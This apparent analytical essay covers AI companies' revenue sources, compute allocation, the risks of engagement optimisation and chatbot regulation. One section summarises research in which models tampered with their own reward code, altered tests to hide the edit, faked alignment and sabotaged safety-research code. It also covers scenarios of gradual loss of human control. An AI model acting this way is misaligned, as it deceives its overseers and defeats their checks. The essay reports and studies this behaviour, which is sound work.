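Advertising in ChatGPT began in February 2026. It had reached a run rate of $100 million by late March, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, and $1 billion by the end of August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it depends heavily on which days a company picks.

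Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). But she had extrapolated the higher figure from Cyber Monday alone, one of the busiest shopping days of the American year, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, a Taiwanese report, and she admitted that it would take time for such revenue to become normal. OpenAI took about $8.2 million that day, compared with about $5.5 million a day before the season began.

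Calculating advertising's share also requires OpenAI's total revenue, but reports of that total conflict. In September, investors heard that the run rate was near $70 billion. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* notes that the company gave a figure of about $50 billion in October. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary, attributes the gap to whether partners' gross revenue is counted. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and keeps $30, OpenAI could count either the full $100 or only the $70 it receives. Counting the full amount makes OpenAI look much bigger.

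The lower figure is more credible. Friar gave it herself in a November interview, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. It also fits OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, a figure that Sostav, a Russian trade site, takes from the Journal. That is $40 billion a year on average, and a company growing quickly through the quarter could well have finished it at $50 billion. At the end of November the rate was still about $50 billion. (The $70 billion figure has survived as a target. OpenAI told investors in October that it expected to reach at least that by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026).)

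| Advertising run rate | Share of $50 billion | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (end of August) | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| $2 billion (before the holidays) | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| $3 billion (Cyber Monday) | 6.0% | 4.3% |

About 4% is probably the best estimate of advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue on an ordinary day in late 2026. The share for the whole year is lower because advertising started from nothing. If revenue grew smoothly between the reported run rates and December kept up Cyber Monday's pace, ads would bring in about $0.8 billion in 2026. That is around 2% of OpenAI's projected total revenue of $35 billion, and about a third of the $2.5 billion in ad revenue it forecast to investors in April.

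### Businesses pay for most of it

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses. Reports by Reuters (*OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, carried by CNA), the Journal (*OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, carried by Mint) and TechCrunch (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*) all paraphrase this claim. The closest direct quotation, from Perez, is that consumer revenue has "been growing" but the enterprise segment "has really taken off".

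OpenAI's filing for a stock market listing is confidential, so outsiders can't look up how its revenue splits between businesses and consumers, but they can check whether Brockman's numbers are consistent. Perez reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew 70% in the third quarter and that business revenue doubled. If businesses supplied a share *e* of revenue at the start of the quarter, they supplied 2*e*/1.7 at the end. The Journal reports that business sales overtook consumer sales during that quarter, so *e* was below 50% and the final share was above 50%. Both reports can be true only if *e* was between 42.5% and 50%, which puts the final share between 50% and 59%.

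This fits OpenAI's statement in March, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI ya vende más a empresas que a usuarios* (2026), that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue. It also means that consumer revenue grew by 40–48% in three months, which doesn't suggest that the company is losing interest in consumers. The calculation assumes that business revenue doubled, but in the Journal's December report, Friar makes the weaker claim that *growth* in that business doubled.

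Anthropic depends much more clearly on businesses. According to the investment research site Sacra, more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These figures group customers by spending rather than type, so the 40 million include small businesses. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share of revenue at roughly 80%.

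Anthropic also earns more than OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi. Together, the two companies took in about $27 billion that quarter. At the pace OpenAI reported in August, advertising supplied about $250 million of this, or just under 1%.

These figures support the view that AI companies make their money from work. Business customers also seem willing to switch suppliers. In the data that Freedom Bunker reproduces, OpenAI's share of what companies spend on the two suppliers rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. The model after GPT-6 was less well received. A company that can lose that much of its share within weeks has a strong reason to please its business customers, although the data can't show whether accuracy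 pleased them.

But charging businesses also creates an incentive to waste users' time. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each token of text. A company that charges this way, unlike one with a flat monthly fee, earns more when a user asks for a thirtieth draft of an email. The Morningstar analyst expects Anthropic to benefit as customers use more tokens for each task.

So far the evidence suggests that Anthropic is not exploiting this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports the company's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic also says that customers want more computing power than it can supply. If so, padding an answer for one customer would mean turning away another, which makes padding less tempting than it would be if Anthropic had idle chips.

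### Why 4% of revenue can still matter

Advertising supplies a small part of the money but affects most users. In March, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, so about 94% of ChatGPT's users were not paying for it. Ads appear on the free version and on Go, the cheapest subscription. If managers changed those versions to earn more from ads, they would change the product that nearly everyone uses, even though OpenAI would still sell mainly to businesses.

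OpenAI told investors in April that advertising would bring in $100 billion by the end of the decade. To grow from $3 billion to $100 billion in four years, ad revenue would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year. In February, Bloomberg's sources said the company was forecasting total revenue of $280 billion in 2030. Together, the forecasts imply that advertising would supply about 36% of revenue, though they come from different months and may not belong to the same plan.

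A New Street Research forecast, reported in Digiday's *In graphic detail*, suggests where that growth might come from. The firm expects chats with ads to rise from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, and their share of all chats to rise from 20% to 28%. These figures imply that total chats would grow about sixfold, from about 230 billion to 1,360 billion. So most of the growth would come from people having more conversations, and much less from OpenAI putting ads in a larger share of them. A company that planned on this basis would have a strong reason to care how often people come back.

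OpenAI may miss these targets by a wide margin. Digiday cites a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad earned American online shops $0.89 on average, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. If advertisers pay proportionally less for ChatGPT ads, OpenAI could give up on the ad business or show more ads to make up for the low price. Showing more ads would make Chen's worry more pressing. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026), Dave Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad sales, says that people are "not coming to ChatGPT to scroll". That describes users' current habits, which OpenAI could try to change.

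Subscription revenue also depends on consumers' habits, because people renew subscriptions to things they keep using. If businesses supply 50–59% of a $50 billion run rate, consumers supply $20–25 billion, most of it from subscriptions. The company's financial interest in engagement is therefore several times larger than its advertising revenue, though much of that may be an interest in being useful.

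### What became of Sora

OpenAI shut its Sora video app in late March 2026, about six months after launching it. The Daily Upside reports that the app cost an estimated $15 million a day to run, and describes the closure as part of a retreat from "side quests" after executives decided to concentrate on businesses and programmers.

At $15 million a day, the app would cost about $5.5 billion a year. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing power for all its work in the first half of 2026. It would be surprising if one video app had cost nearly a third as much, so the estimate may be too high or may describe only the busiest weeks. Even a quarter of that amount would have been a lot to spend on an app that had not yet shown how it would make money.

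Chen can cite Sora as proof that the diversion he fears happens. But it lasted only half a year, and OpenAI ended it for commercial reasons, without an outside body forcing the decision. It is also unclear whether the chips went to science. Altman said OpenAI needed them for automated researchers and companies, and the executives' new priorities were business customers and programming tools. The chips may eventually help a model cure a disease, but for now most of them have probably moved from making videos to writing software.

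Ads in ChatGPT are less likely to be dropped as Sora was. Sora needed a great deal of computing power for every video, whereas an ad appears below an answer that OpenAI would have produced anyway, so it costs little extra and brings in money. If advertising takes chips from science, it will do so slowly, by making it worthwhile to serve many more free conversations.

### How the companies divide their chips

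Anthropic's filing offers the best view so far of how an AI company uses its computing power. Tom's Hardware combined the published accounts with its own estimates for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $5.93 billion | 66% |

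Ending every free conversation with Claude would release at most 7% of Anthropic's computing power. Some paying users also chat for fun. If computing power for paying customers is divided in proportion to revenue, the smaller customers, who bring in 26% of revenue, use another 7% of the total. Everything that might count as consumer use would then come to at most about 14%, including a good deal of serious work. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because heavy subscribers may use more computing power per dollar than big companies do.

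OpenAI has published nothing comparable for 2026. The research institute Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion in 2024 on *inference* (running finished models for users). Research and development took nearly three quarters of the combined total that year, a little more than at Anthropic in 2026.

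Those figures are old, and ChatGPT has since gained hundreds of millions of non-paying users. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion. Free conversations almost certainly account for more than 7% of those costs, since OpenAI has far more free users than Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can say how much more.

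A large research budget at an AI company also doesn't imply a large science budget, because "research" there mostly means research on AI. Epoch AI found that the final training of released models took only a small share of research spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company at the frontier has to spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work, and those experiments might make models better at chemistry, at selling or at both.

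thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Chips used for this are not being used for either engagement or biology. People who expect the resulting AI to become very good at biology will see this as the fastest route to a cure, while those who agree with Emilia Javorsky that medicine is short of data and trials will see several billion dollars that could have been spent on them.

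All of this concerns a few companies, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably used outside frontier AI. Some of that power presumably runs social media feeds and the systems that choose their ads. If so, the largest diversion of AI towards engagement may be at companies that Chen's critics don't have in mind when they say that AI firms are paid for accuracy.

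### What the companies produced in science

OpenAI made its largest scientific release of 2026 on 6 October, publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone with the software can rerun these checks, so readers don't have to trust the model or OpenAI. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean version states the same theorem as the manuscript, and decide whether the theorem is new or interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. The number of important, correct results is therefore bound to be smaller than 722.

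In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The reported dispute is about credit, which matters here because, if the Copenhagen group is right, the discovery came more from years of ordinary university research than from how Anthropic chose to use its chips.

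Google DeepMind's scientific record is longer. AlphaFold's popularity among researchers is a reasonable sign that it works, because they can compare its predictions with their own experiments. The cancer drugs from DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, must go through clinical trials before anyone can know whether they help patients.

DeepMind, the AI company with the strongest scientific record, also shows that making money from attention can coexist with doing science, though not that it usually does. Its parent company is one of the world's largest sellers of advertising, at more than $80 billion a quarter according to The Daily Upside. That is more than a hundred times the rate that ChatGPT's ads reached on Cyber Monday. Google can afford research with no immediate return because its ads are so profitable. OpenAI, which was losing more than it earned in the third quarter, can't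 yet do the same.

These results don't show how much effort went into each of them. Producing seven hundred manuscripts might have used a large part of a data centre for months, or it might have taken a few spare weekends with a model that OpenAI had trained for programmers. In the second case, commercial work would have helped mathematics almost by accident.

### Two claims about what displaces science

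The figures for 2026 give more support to the claim that business automation displaces science than to the claim that engagement does. Businesses supply most of the money at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI closed its main entertainment product to concentrate on business customers. Anthropic says demand exceeds its supply of chips, and most of that demand, measured in dollars, comes from companies. A scientist who wants more computing power from Anthropic competes mostly with programmers and bankers, along with Anthropic's own AI researchers.

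If business automation is science's main competitor for resources, making chatbots less addictive would do little for science. That would weaken Chen's inference from bad chatbots to a misdirected field. His other complaints would still stand, because a chatbot can flatter a billion people without taking many chips away from other uses.

Ghosh and colleagues, who think that investment in chatbots has made other kinds of AI harder to obtain, might reply that engagement and automation rely on the same technology. The same model chats with a teenager and writes code for a bank, so splitting its costs between the two uses is partly arbitrary. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". This is a fair point about training costs, but it applies less to the chips that run the finished model, since a company can log who is using them and for what.

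Shares alone would not be enough to test either claim. Suppose a company gives scientific work 10 chips out of 100 one year and 12 out of 200 the next. Science's share has fallen from 10% to 6%, but it has two more chips, and it might have had fewer if revenue from the new products had not paid for the expansion. Measuring displacement requires knowing where the chips would have gone otherwise.

Sora's closure offers an unusually good chance to find out how much computing power the app was taking from science. OpenAI could publish how much the closure released and what used it over the next three months. If, of every 100 chips released, 70 went to programming tools, 25 to training and 5 to scientific projects, then the app had been keeping 5 of every 100 chips from science. If 60 went to scientific projects, Chen would have been right about at least one product.

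OpenAI's results last autumn might help test whether business automation takes computing power from science. The company's November revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, so it may have had spare chips that it had intended for customers. If scientific teams received those chips, business demand had probably been keeping science short of computing power. If OpenAI used them to train its next commercial model, as seems more likely, then customer demand was not scientists' main competition for chips.

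Each claim would need a few regular figures as well:

- **For engagement:** computing power for free chat, paid consumer chat, and research whose purpose is to raise ratings or return visits, along with the number of researchers who move between that work and scientific projects.
- **For business automation:** the same figures for business products, and how much of the business use is itself science. A drug company that runs Claude on its trial data is a business customer, and counting its chips as lost to science would be a mistake.

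For both, companies would have to say how many requests for computing power their scientific teams made, how many they refused, and which projects got the chips instead. These records probably exist in some form, since a company short of chips must decide every week who gets them. Publishing them would give rivals a good idea of the company's plans, but a confidential audit that released only the totals would avoid most of this problem.

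## Whether the effects would last, and what could correct them

A chatbot that flatters people is a faulty product, and companies usually fix faulty products. It threatens the long-term future only if something stops people from fixing it, or if it leads people to make a bad decision that nobody can reverse.

Suppose a fault does one unit of harm in its first year, and a share *r* of each year's harm carries over into the next. The total harm is then 1/(1 − *r*). If 10% carries over, the total is about 1.1, barely more than the first year's harm. If 90% carries over, the total is 10, and if all of it carries over, the total grows without limit. So the long-term case against optimising AI for engagement depends mostly on whether *r* is high. It could be high because flattery weakens the judgement people need to correct it, because bad behaviour spreads within and between models, or because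 society comes to depend on systems it can no longer redirect.

### Many people reasoning with flatterers

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were surer that they had been right after a single conversation with a chatbot that took their side. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier stresses that participants in these experiments also couldn't tell the flattering answers from the balanced ones and rated both as equally neutral. People can discount flattery when they recognise it, but when they don't recognise it, they may keep much the same opinions and change their minds less often.

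A small loss of this kind can change a collective decision. At a town meeting of 200 people about flood defences, for example, 80 might start with the right view and 120 with the wrong one. If discussion persuades a quarter of those who are wrong and misleads a twentieth of those who are right, 30 people switch to the right view and 4 switch away from it, so the right view wins with 106 votes. If everyone has already talked the matter over with a flattering chatbot, and this halves both rates, only 15 people switch to the right view and 2 switch away. The right view then loses with 93 votes, 13 fewer than before, although most people's opinions are the same in both cases.

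The same could happen with decisions about AI itself. A minister who fears advanced AI and a colleague who finds the fear silly might each ask a chatbot for advice and come away more confident in their own view. But flattery changed the outcome in the example only because the vote was close. If 150 people had started on the right side, it would have made no difference.

Schneier expects AI to do more damage than social media, and he thinks the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated. But field experiments on social media have found smaller effects than his comparison suggests.

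In the best-known experiment, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to change people's feeds for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Some kept the usual algorithmically ranked feed, and others saw the newest posts first. The second group spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm was holding people's attention. Yet removing it did not measurably change how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

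The experiment couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because the participants still lived among people with the old feed and read the same news. Three months is also short compared with the years most of them had spent on Facebook. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Science* that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the standard feed in the experiment probably contained less misinformation than normal.

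Two later experiments on X did find political effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) worked without the company's help, giving 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that re-sorted their feeds. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the extension showed them either more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The shift was small, but the researchers compare it to roughly three years of ordinary change in American opinion.

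*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether effects last. The researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some questions, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who moved away from it did not shift back by a comparable amount, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Neither switch measurably changed how much people disliked the other party.

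So removing the cause doesn't always remove the effect. A chatbot has no accounts to follow, but it may store its user's opinions, and the user may get into the habit of asking it first. Nobody has run a comparable experiment to see whether people recover their willingness to apologise or change their minds after a few months without a flattering chatbot.

The direct use of chatbots in politics still seems limited. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a survey in which only 9% of respondents planned to use language models to research the American midterm elections. It adds that many more people see AI summaries in search results without seeking them out. It also cites a study in which a model gave people wrong information. The share willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose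 from 40% to 76%. If these are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. It is alarming how readily people believed a wrong chatbot, but the study doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong or whether training on popularity makes them so.

The best objection to this route is that chatbots can also improve public judgement. Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Dan Williams expects chatbots to move opinion towards experts. In the town meeting, more people would have changed their minds if the chatbot had politely told them they were wrong. Which effect is larger depends on how companies train their models, and the present evidence doesn't settle it. The danger is probably greatest in small, powerful groups, such as a cabinet or a company board, where one or two people's mistaken confidence can decide the outcome instead of being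 averaged out across a large electorate.

### From flattery to cheating

Training can also teach a model something broader than its developers intended. A model rewarded for agreeing with users might learn only to agree, or it might learn to do whatever gets a high score. The second lesson would be much more dangerous in a system that writes software or does research.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways. It could first earn rewards by matching a user's politics, then by praising poor work, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. The researchers then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. They had not trained it to do this, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and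 in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model that had not trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

One trial in about 700 is rare, although a model that handles millions of tasks would get through 700 quickly. The researchers had designed the tasks to make cheating easy, and the model was much less capable than today's. The result also came from training on the whole series of tasks, so it doesn't show that flattery alone would have led to tampering. When the researchers retrained the model to stop flattering and cheating on the earlier tasks, tampering became less common but didn't disappear.

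Anthropic's later study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), used programming tasks from the company's real training. The researchers had a model read documents describing ways to cheat at such tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass, and then rewarded it for passing the tests. Around the time the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in ways unrelated to passing programming tests. It became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to fake agreement with its developers' aims. When asked to help write code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

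In follow-up experiments, ordinary RLHF on conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on some of the programming tasks. A company that trains a chatbot this way could therefore remove the misconduct its raters see and leave the rest. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it kept cheating but mostly stopped behaving badly elsewhere. The spread of bad behaviour seems to depend on whether the model learns cheating as a forbidden act or as part of the exercise, which gives developers a simple remedy.

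This study supports Ryan Greenblatt's worry more than Edwin Chen's, because the model's bad habit came from an automatic check on code and had nothing to do with popularity. Flattery may also be less likely than cheating to spread to other behaviour, since a model that praises a mediocre poem may be doing roughly what the poet hoped for, whereas one that breaks a test is acting against its instructions. Denison and colleagues give some evidence that flattery and cheating are connected, but no published experiment has measured whether a model trained on real users' thumbs-ups goes on to sabotage code.

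Habits might also pass from one model to the next. Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote, and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that this can transmit traits that no reader would notice in the text. The researchers made one model fond of owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls too. The effect usually depended on both models having started from the same base model. If flattery can be passed on this way, a successor already trained on a flattering model's output could keep the habit after that model was withdrawn. The company could remove it by starting again from clean data, but that would be expensive.

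### Losing the ability to change course

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, makes the argument that ties proxies most closely to the long-term future. It describes how a world full of capable AI could go wrong without any sudden disaster. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure but badly for goals that they can't. For example, it is easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to raise their reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Christiano argued that as AI becomes more powerful, progress on measurable goals will outpace progress on the others.

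At first people notice the gap, as the café owner did when the rent fell due, and replace the bad measure with a better one. But each new measure leads to more sophisticated ways of satisfying it, and in time people can no longer tell whether the numbers reflect anything they care about. By then, many companies and governments depend on the systems that produce the numbers, and anyone attempting reform faces systems that are very good at keeping things as they are. The second half of Christiano's essay covers a separate danger, AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

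Approval is an especially bad proxy because people also use it to detect problems. Customers of a factory that optimises the wrong measure of steel quality will still complain when the steel breaks. But optimising a chatbot for user satisfaction may reduce the complaints from which the company would have learned that something was wrong. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, satisfaction rose while the assistant's claims became less reliable.

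*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why people would be unable to object. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, produce the culture and run the administration, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce each other. A company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend some of the money on lobbying, and a government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less to fear from displaced voters. Companies and governments that hold back would fall behind their competitors. All of this could happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner.

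On this view, optimising for engagement would contribute by affecting culture. If AI systems write most of what people read and supply most of their conversation, the ideas that spread will be the ones that hold attention, whether or not they help people defend their interests. This is a modest part of the argument, because automation would still make workers less necessary even if every AI company stopped optimising for engagement.

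The evidence for this route consists of mechanisms and analogies, such as the comparison with states that live on oil revenue and so need little consent from their taxpayers. No experiment could test the whole route. Critics can also ask why people who still control governments, armies and most property would lose their influence over many years without using it to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each step looks profitable to whoever takes it, but voters have stopped profitable activities before.

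An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University raises a different objection. It describes AI as a "social technology", a system that, like a market or a bureaucracy, simplifies a complicated world so that large numbers of people can act together. A price omits most of what went into making a product, and an official form omits most of a person's life. These systems have no intentions, and they have always looked monstrous to the people they harm. The essay treats sweeping forecasts about superhuman AI as myths and predicts that AI will solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

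This weakens the prediction of permanent loss, because societies have lived with badly chosen measures for two centuries and have often reformed them. But it supports the first half of Christiano's argument, that large systems run on measures that leave things out. The disagreement is about whether people will keep the ability to notice and object. In earlier reforms, people noticed the problems themselves. If they increasingly ask AI systems what is wrong with their institutions, they will need those systems to answer honestly even when the answer is unwelcome. This is the strongest long-term reason to care about flattery, although it depends on people relying on AI more than they do now.

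### What companies can correct by themselves

The fastest correction is to withdraw a model, as OpenAI did within days with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. This works when the fault is obvious and an earlier version without it is available, but not when every version has the fault to some degree. Developers also can't fully withdraw a model they have released for download, because anyone with a copy can keep using it.

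Competition works more slowly and corrects the faults that customers notice. It should therefore be more reliable at correcting chatbots that invent court cases than chatbots that praise weak business plans. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is part of the problem, because a company that gives up a popular but harmful feature loses users to one that doesn't. Complaints after the release of the less flattering GPT-5 showed how this could happen. Competition would be more useful if customers could compare products on honesty before choosing, but somebody else would have to measure it.

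Companies could also measure something better than immediate approval. In the RLHS experiment, models served simulated customers better when trained on ratings collected after the consequences were known. Research on X gives some support for asking people to reflect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that X's ranking promoted angry political posts that users said they did not want. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other political side. People can sincerely prefer an echo chamber, so even a considered judgement measures satisfaction and can favour content that is false.

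Delayed ratings can also miss the people with the worst experiences, because they may have stopped using the chatbot. Suppose that 40% of users regret following a chatbot's advice. A month later, 30% of the satisfied users answer the company's survey, but only 10% of the others do, since many of them have left. For every 100 users, 18 satisfied people and 4 unhappy ones reply, so only 4 of the 22 replies, or about 18%, express regret. Unless the company followed up the people who left, perhaps by paying them to respond, its improved measure would again favour the models that please the users who stay.

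Independent audits would help with promises that outsiders can't check, such as OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent. An auditor would need to see which user signals a company rewards, how heavily it weights each one, and the A/B test results for both rejected and released versions. Reading documents may not be enough, because a signal with a small weight can have a large effect when a model is heavily optimised. The most informative audit would repeat part of the experiment proposed earlier, by having the company train a version without user data. That takes a lot of computing power, so it would be reasonable to demand it only for the most widely used models, or when less demanding tests have found a problem.

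### What the laws forbid

Three governments have acted or proposed to act on products that encourage dependence. China went furthest, with rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysed an earlier draft and traces the rules partly to deaths linked to chatbots in the United States, which Chinese policy discussions often cite.

Several articles of the Chinese rules address engagement. According to the full translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 8 forbids services from pandering excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and harms their real relationships. Article 18 requires a reminder every two hours of continuous use. Article 19 says that when users ask to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

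Article 10 comes closest to regulating the training goal, by forbidding companies to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction a "service goal". Training a model with a reward for emotional dependence would presumably break this rule. But a company could comply on paper by naming helpfulness as its goal and then measuring it by thumbs-ups and return visits, which is roughly how OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o began. Article 11 requires training data to be lawfully sourced, cleaned, labelled and routinely checked, but doesn't specify whose approval a model may learn from. Article 16 limits training more concretely. It requires separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise, but ordinary feedback, such as a thumbs-up on an answer about coffee, would probably not count as sensitive.

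The rules are also narrow in scope. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they exclude work assistants, question-answering services, education and scientific research, as long as these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules probably wouldn't cover the café budget, Chen's 30 drafts of an email, his question about Tokyo, or most of the flattery that spoils decisions at work.

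The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which matters far more. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that shortly before the rules took effect, three large platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced they were suspending their AI agent features. That suggests companies took the rules seriously, though it doesn't show that the remaining products flatter people less.

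Some Chinese experts hope that the rules will change what the industry builds. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes the law professor Chen Liang, who expects companies to stop pursuing "stickiness" and resources to flow to applications of real social value. Edwin Chen hopes for the same shift, but banning one use of money doesn't determine what companies will spend it on instead. A company that closes its virtual companion service may move the staff to either drug discovery or online shopping.

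California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed in October 2025, it requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Where a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and must take measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not forbid companies to train for engagement or approval.

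Legislators considered an early version of the bill that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but that requirement was dropped. A second bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or safety. This is the fault that the experiments on sycophancy measure, though the bill would have covered only children. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that such broad restrictions might end up banning the products for minors altogether.

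*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) concludes that American laws leave people's relationships with chatbots to their own choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China's approach writes social values into the product's design. This is mostly fair to California, apart from its additional rules for minors. But the comparison makes it easy to miss an advantage of the American approach, which is that officials who decide what a chatbot should value can also make it less truthful. Article 8 of China's rules forbids content that goes against "core socialist values" alongside content that encourages addiction, so a model can become less flattering to its users while becoming more flattering to its government. CSIS cites a study in which 75.3% of Chinese models' answers in Chinese were more favourable to the regime than their English counterparts.

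The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds of feature that adults could switch off under Article 17: automatic play without regular breaks, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for using a product at set times or more often, and features that simulate personal relationships. Minors should not have these features at all. A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would deal with addictive design aimed at minors in AI companions and general chatbots, but adults could apparently still switch the listed features off in those products.

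Flattery is not on the list, so a user could perhaps switch off a chatbot's affectionate persona and still receive answers from a model that learned to agree with her. The proposal could still affect training indirectly. The right to switch features off applies when a company intends its design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* points out that a company's own data may settle whether the effect was foreseeable, because it is hard for a company to claim otherwise after testing and refining a feature to increase the time people spend. A regulator might ask for records such as OpenAI's A/B test in which users of one version of GPT-4o were more likely to return. Companies might respond by measuring less, which would make harm harder to find.

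| | China | California | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Proposed in November 2026 |
| Covers | Services with continuing emotional interaction | Companion chatbots | Digital products sold to consumers |
| Main rule on dependence | No pandering that fosters dependence, and a reminder every two hours | Break reminders every three hours for known minors | Adults can switch off four kinds of addictive feature |
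| Strongest sanction | Order to stop the service | Lawsuits by people harmed | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
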